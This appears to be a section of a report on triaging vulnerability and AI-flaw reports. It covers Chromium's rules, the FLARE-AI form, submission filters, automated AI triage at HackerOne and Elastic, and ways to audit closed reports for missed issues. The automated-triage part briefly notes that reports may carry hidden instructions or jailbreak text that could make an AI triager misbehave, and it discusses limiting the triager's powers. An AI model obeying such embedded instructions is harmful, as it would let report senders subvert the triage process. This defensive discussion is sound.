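Before trying to understand or reproduce a security bug, the shepherd checks that the reporter has sent suitable evidence. A claim that an attacker could run code on a user's computer needs a proof of concept, and a claim that a web page can fake part of the browser's interface needs a short video. A demonstration of mere "weird behavior" doesn't count. If the evidence is missing, the shepherd closes the report and says what it lacks.

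Shepherds merge duplicates using suggestions from the bug tracker. They rate each bug's severity before anyone reproduces it, and pass low-severity reports to the relevant part of the project without testing them. For the rest, an automated system called ClusterFuzz can usually run the demonstration and identify which versions have the bug.

Chromium has separate advice for reports that an AI seems to have written. The warning signs in its *Shepherding AI Reports* include references to irrelevant vulnerabilities, demonstrations that call nonexistent functions, and dozens of reports a day from one person. Shepherds, who triage the reports, should skip the prose, look at the code without running it, and check whether any crash record is plausible. They can close a report without detailed analysis if it has neither a simple demonstration that looks workable nor a believable crash record. Chromium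 accepts that some AI-written reports are valid, but lets shepherds leave them until after good human-written ones.

Under these rules, shepherds close any report that isn't "probably valid" and lean towards closing when in doubt. Read literally, that sets a threshold near 50 per cent, far above the 2 per cent in the earlier example of a $200 check. A full queue justifies some of the difference. Closing a report is also easy to reverse, because the reporter can file a new one with better evidence, but this only helps people who can get that evidence. Chromium gives no estimate of how many real bugs it loses.

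Another version of the guide has a more lenient option for what Chromium calls theoretical issues, which could be real but lack evidence that an attacker could reach or exploit them. Shepherds can pass these to engineers if they clearly mark them as speculative and give them a lower priority. An AI developer would need this option more than Chromium does, because so many of its reports would fall between a demonstrated flaw and an obvious mistake.

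### Fitting the stages to AI flaws

Under Chromium's rules, a shepherd would probably close the report of the stranger's invoice within a minute. An AI developer could still base the evidence it asks for on the type of claim, as Chromium does, but ask for things an honest reporter is likely to have. The table below is a suggestion and doesn't describe any developer's current practice.

| What the reporter suspects | What to ask for | First check | If the check settles nothing |
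|---|---|---|---|
| A leak of someone else's data | The time, account and product | Search the server logs | Keep the report and compare it with later ones |
| A jailbreak | The full prompt and reply | Compare with known techniques, then rerun | Pass dangerous subjects to specialists, marked as speculative |
| A harmful action by an agent | The time and the task | Read the agent's activity log | Watch for the same action in other logs |
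| Bad advice | The conversation | Count similar complaints | Review them together if the number rises |

The researcher who reported the invoice would get an automatic acknowledgement and a reference number. An engineer could then search the logs for the minute she gave. This would have to happen before the company deleted the logs, so a report of a possible leak shouldn't wait behind a long queue of jailbreak reports. If staff found nothing, they could tell her what they had checked and what would make them look again, then close the report without penalising her.

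A developer that counts complaints needs a rule for when to act. Suppose it normally gets two complaints a month about a chatbot's advice on one drug, and eight arrive in one month. If the complaints are independent, chance alone would produce eight or more only about once in a thousand months, so someone should read all eight. A developer that tracks a thousand subjects this way should expect about one such alarm a month even when nothing has changed, which is manageable.

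### FLARE-AI's short form

Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing forms and then built FLARE-AI, a reporting system that covers every kind of flaw but is designed to keep the form short. The table compares FLARE-AI with nine of the forms it could replace or send reports to, as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Form | Compulsory fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | 4 | 7 |
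| Anthropic, security flaws | 5 | 9–20 |
| **FLARE-AI** | 6 | 17–30 |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 |
| Google, AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE, attacks on AI | 15 | 53 |
| CISA, security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 |

A reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system uses the first two answers to choose the later questions, so someone reporting an accidental data leak need not answer questions about attackers. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the reporter gets advice on which authorities to contact, because even possessing such material as evidence may be a crime.

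Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine people from AI developers and fourteen academics. Reporters wanted a simple form, while recipients wanted enough detail for triage. The team compromised on six compulsory fields and a longer optional path. In some sessions, security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. They ran into ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed.

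An "unknown" option is important for doubtful reports because without one, people have to guess or give up. The researcher with the invoice would have trouble with the first question, since she doesn't know whether the stranger exists, let alone whether a leak has harmed him. If she guesses wrong, she may see the wrong follow-up questions.

The sessions tested whether people could use the prototypes, and Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates and triage efficiency to future research. There was also little triage to measure when the system launched in July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes it as still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. A developer could test the idea by showing half its visitors a short form and half a long one, then comparing how many real issues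 each group reported and how long staff spent on them.

When routing works fully, one person will be able to send the same report to many organisations. This would help greatly with a jailbreak that works on every company's model. Zhu and colleagues say that notifying a dozen organisations separately can now take a day or more. However, if a dozen developers each spend $200 checking the same false alarm, one mistaken report costs $2,400. They could avoid most of that expense by letting one organisation check first and share the result.

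### Queues built never to miss anything

Casey Ellis, who helped design the triage queues at the bounty platform Bugcrowd, now thinks the industry built such queues on an assumption that no longer holds. Ellis (2026) explains in *Needle problem?* that the designers would do almost anything to avoid turning away a real vulnerability. He still agrees with their reasoning. A false alarm wastes an hour, but a programme that misses a real issue loses the bug and the trust of the researcher who reported it, and the next person to find the bug may use it in an attack.

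The trouble, in his view, is that every plausible report then gets the benefit of the doubt and takes an hour of a skilled person's time. This was manageable when few reports were plausible but wrong, but it no longer is, because AI can now produce such reports in bulk.

Ellis illustrates this with figures from a talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's queue. Microsoft receives about 10,000 submissions a month, ten times as many as before. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42 per cent and has fallen to 24 per cent, and engineers need at least an hour to confirm that a reported issue doesn't exist. Even at the lower rate, checking such reports takes at least 2,400 hours a month, roughly the working time of fifteen engineers. With 1,000 reports a month at the worst rate, it would have taken at least 420 hours. These figures come from one listener's notes, but they fit what happened at curl,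 where the number of false alarms rose even as reports improved.

Ellis calls it a "Band-Aid" to restrict who may submit reports. He accepts restrictions as a way to buy time but thinks they are wrong in the long run, because a vulnerability is a risk no matter who finds it. He would rather improve triage and give researchers better training and tools. Google went further and paused product reports to its open-source bounty for everyone. The pause lasts until the end of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*.

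Ellis is persuasive about how much time full investigations take, but he doesn't show how many real issues programmes miss because of the restrictions, and a small team may have no better way to free up time. His argument suggests a compromise that Chromium already partly follows. A programme can accept a report from anyone but promise it only five minutes, then decide whether to spend the rest of the hour based on what it finds.

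### What each filter removes and what it may lose

Most programmes also use filters to reduce the number of reports that need a person's attention.

| Filter and example | Published evidence that it removes false alarms | Real issues most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration: GitHub | None | Flaws that appear rarely or depend on hidden servers |
| Reputation: HackerOne | Invalid share fell from 54% to about 25% after several changes | Newcomers' findings |
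| Identity check: HackerOne | None | Findings from people who need anonymity |
| Burned fee: Ethereum | None | Doubtful findings and any that earn no reward |
| Automatic closing: HackerOne | Accuracy at least equal to human analysts', by its own account | Honest reports with thin evidence |

None of this evidence comes from an independent test, and none of it includes a count of real issues lost.

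GitHub's demand for a working proof of concept probably removes many false alarms. Help Net Security reports that GitHub's team was receiving many submissions that had no proof of concept or described theoretical attacks that failed under examination. The best available estimate of how many real vulnerabilities the demand also excludes comes from Ni and colleagues' JavaScript study, in which a similar rule excluded almost half. A skilled person might do better than the study's tool, but probably not on a fault like the one behind the invoice.

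Programmes can use reputation either to rank reports or to exclude people. Chromium's shepherds use it to decide what to read first, while HackerOne offers programmes a minimum standard that researchers must meet before submitting. Ranking is safer, but if the queue never empties, people at the bottom never get a reply. A programme can prevent this by reserving some time for unknown reporters. If a team with 40 hours a week reserves eight, it can spend five minutes on each of 96 such reporters.

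Between July and September 2026, HackerOne began requiring people to verify their identity before submitting to bounties, though not to its other disclosure programmes. This should make penalties work better, because someone with a bad record can no longer just open a new account. HackerOne still received 22 per cent more reports in that quarter than in the one before, according to *Navigating the AI Wave*, by its operations chief (Lee, 2026). Volume might have grown faster without the check, but Lee doesn't say how many reports it stopped. An identity check also rules out anonymous reports, though only three of the twelve forms in Longpre and colleagues' survey allow them.

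Anyone who reports a flaw in the Ethereum blockchain through its bounty form must first "burn", or permanently destroy, a small amount of its cryptocurrency. The fee is non-refundable, and the form advises people to submit only if they are sure that the flaw is in scope and have a clear proof of concept. We can see whom a fee of, say, $20 would discourage by adding it to the reporter's effort in the earlier formula.

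| Reporter | Submitting pays above, with no fee | With a $20 fee |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written report, $500 reward | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Careful person, $500 reward | 10% | 14% |
| Three sentences, credit worth $60 | 8% | 42% |

The fee strongly deters mass-produced reports but barely affects a careful person who hopes for a large reward. In an unpaid safety channel, it would drive away the people a low bar is meant to attract. A deposit that the programme returned after any honest report, right or wrong, would do much less harm. However, staff would have to judge honesty, and having to pay would still put some people off.

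Merging duplicates saves work without turning anyone away, but two reports that look alike may describe different flaws, and even true duplicates can contain new evidence. Suppose two reports each include a model-generated invoice naming a stranger. If a triager files the second under "model invents customers" without noticing that both invoices name the same person, the programme loses its best evidence of a leak. The reporter can't easily correct the mistake. Chromium, for example, doesn't let reporters see the report theirs was merged into unless it is already public. Staff should keep the time and details from every duplicate and compare them before closing it.

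### Automated triage

HackerOne's AI agents now process close to half of all reports. They close those they judge to be clearly spam, duplicates, "informative" or "not applicable". Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but he gives no error rates. He also says HackerOne processed about 2.4 times as many reports in October 2026 as a year earlier. Report volume in the third quarter was up 130 per cent on the previous year, so the increase mostly shows that triage kept pace.

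An honest report of the invoice might also be labelled "informative" or "not applicable", even though it is not a clear-cut case. As a safeguard, HackerOne has a person review an automatically closed report if the researcher comments on it. But a researcher who is sure of her finding is much more likely to object than one who already suspected she was wrong. Bugcrowd describes a more cautious process, in which a member of its triage team reviews every automated submission.

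The software company Elastic has an AI system that reads reports, compares them with company rules and recommends a verdict. A second AI reviewer forms its own view before seeing the first one's, and a person makes the final decision. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the system agreed with staff on 85 per cent of 764 past reports. It processes a typical report for about $2, whereas a senior engineer would need 30 to 60 minutes.

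The agreement rate is a poor measure of how many valid reports the system would miss. On an earlier sample of 300 reports, Elastic's system agreed with staff 84 per cent of the time, and staff had accepted 68 per cent of the reports that the system would have accepted. Elastic doesn't give the number of valid reports in the sample. If 30 of every 100 were valid, these two figures imply that the system would have rejected about 4 of the 30. If only 20 were valid, it would have rejected about 12 of the 20, and a system that rejected every report would still have agreed with staff 80 per cent of the time.

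Elastic also counts its staff's past decisions as the right answers. If staff wrongly closed a report and the system would close it too, the test records a success. The test can therefore show that the system makes the same decisions as the staff, but not that either is right.

When Elastic tested the system on all 3,317 of its past reports, it found problems that the sample had not shown. The system was too strict with reports of cross-site scripting, an attack that runs the attacker's code in another user's browser. Elastic improved the results by giving the system examples and the share of reports that staff had accepted in each category, so that it would require stronger evidence in categories where few reports had been valid. This is a sensible use of base rates, but it could become self-confirming if Elastic later updated those rates with verdicts reached under the stricter standard.

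The system also needs to know the product. Nitu argues in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, published by the software company Splunk, that a general-purpose model can summarise a report but can't reliably triage it without knowledge of the product. For example, an automated triager at Anthropic would need to know that the company publishes Claude's system prompts, so extracting one isn't a leak.

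Elastic considers instructions hidden in a report the most likely attack on its system, so it doesn't let its agent send messages or change anything outside the system. AI developers face a further difficulty. A good jailbreak report contains text written to make a model misbehave, so even an honest report could make an automated triager malfunction. Developers should restrict the triager's powers as Elastic does, and send jailbreak reports to a person if the triager gives an odd verdict or none.

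### When the sender does the checking

Anthropic and OpenAI also send reports, because their models find flaws in other people's software, and as senders they do much of the checking themselves. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before the company reports it. Anthropic labels findings that came from AI, includes a possible fix where it can, and contacts a project to agree on a pace before sending it many reports. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI also promises to validate and prioritise findings, and describes its approach as "high scale and low friction".

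The two companies differ most on deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish critical and high-severity ones after 30 days and others after 45 days, or as soon as a fix is out. It previously allowed 90 days. OpenAI sets no deadline by default because it expects its models to find more complex bugs that take longer to fix, but it reserves the right to publish.

Checking by the sender doesn't solve every problem. Nearly all of the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner sent curl were real bugs, but few were vulnerabilities. It isn't clear whether a person had confirmed each one first. Anthropic usually defers to maintainers who disagree with it about severity, which at least avoids long disputes like the one curl had over a CVE.

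Outsiders who report flaws to AI developers can't take on the same duty to confirm them. Anthropic can assign a specialist to confirm a bug in public code, but someone who gets one strange reply from a chatbot has no staff or logs to check it with. Developers could still ask more of companies that search for flaws in bulk than of ordinary users. Agreeing on a pace with a prolific sender would work better than Apple's fixed limit on open reports, because the sender could report the worst flaws first.

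Developers could also treat outside reporters as they expect to be treated when they report findings themselves. When Anthropic reports a finding and the maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, it aims to refer the finding to an outside coordinator. If developers gave outsiders the same option, a researcher who was ignored, as Barton-Cooper was by xAI, could take the report to a coordinator.

### Looking for missed issues among closed reports

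A programme can re-examine a random sample of its closed reports to estimate how many real issues it wrongly closed. Suppose staff closed 1,000 reports last year, reopen 100 at random and find one real issue. The simplest estimate is that 1 per cent of the closed reports, or about 10, described real issues.

A single finding leaves the number of missed issues very uncertain. The usual 95 per cent range runs from under 1 to about 54, though the true number must be at least 1 because staff found one. If about 54 had been missed, a sample of 100 would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of containing one or none. Had staff found none, the same method would still give an upper limit of about 36.

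This range is too wide to show whether the programme is closing too many reports. The earlier threshold of 2 per cent would be 20 of the 1,000, and the audit is compatible with both 10 and more than 40.

Staff can learn more from the same work by sampling the riskiest closures more heavily. Suppose they closed 100 of the 1,000 reports because they couldn't reproduce the problem, and that group contains 8 of the 10 missed issues. If they re-examine 50 of those and 50 of the rest, they will find about 4 real issues in the first 50. That suggests a rate of 8 per cent, with a plausible range of about 2.2 to 19 per cent. Even the low end is above the threshold, so they should check the other 50 in that group as well. They should also take separate samples of reports that an AI system closed and of any category where a filter may be too strict, such as Elastic's cross-site scripting reports.

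The second check must be better than the first. If staff rerun each prompt ten times, as they did originally, they will find only about 40 per cent of flaws that appear in one attempt in twenty. If all the missed issues were of that kind, an estimate of 10 missed issues should be about 25. Auditors should use server logs or many more attempts, and shouldn't see the original verdict before reaching their own. They also need the old logs and, ideally, the old version of the model, so monthly audits will work better than one at the end of the year.

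When a fee or an identity check stops someone from submitting a report, the programme has nothing to audit later. It can still measure how many real issues it misses this way by waiving the requirement for a random sample of visitors, perhaps one in twenty, and fully checking every report they send. If these visitors report more real issues per person than those who face the requirement, it is keeping some real issues out.
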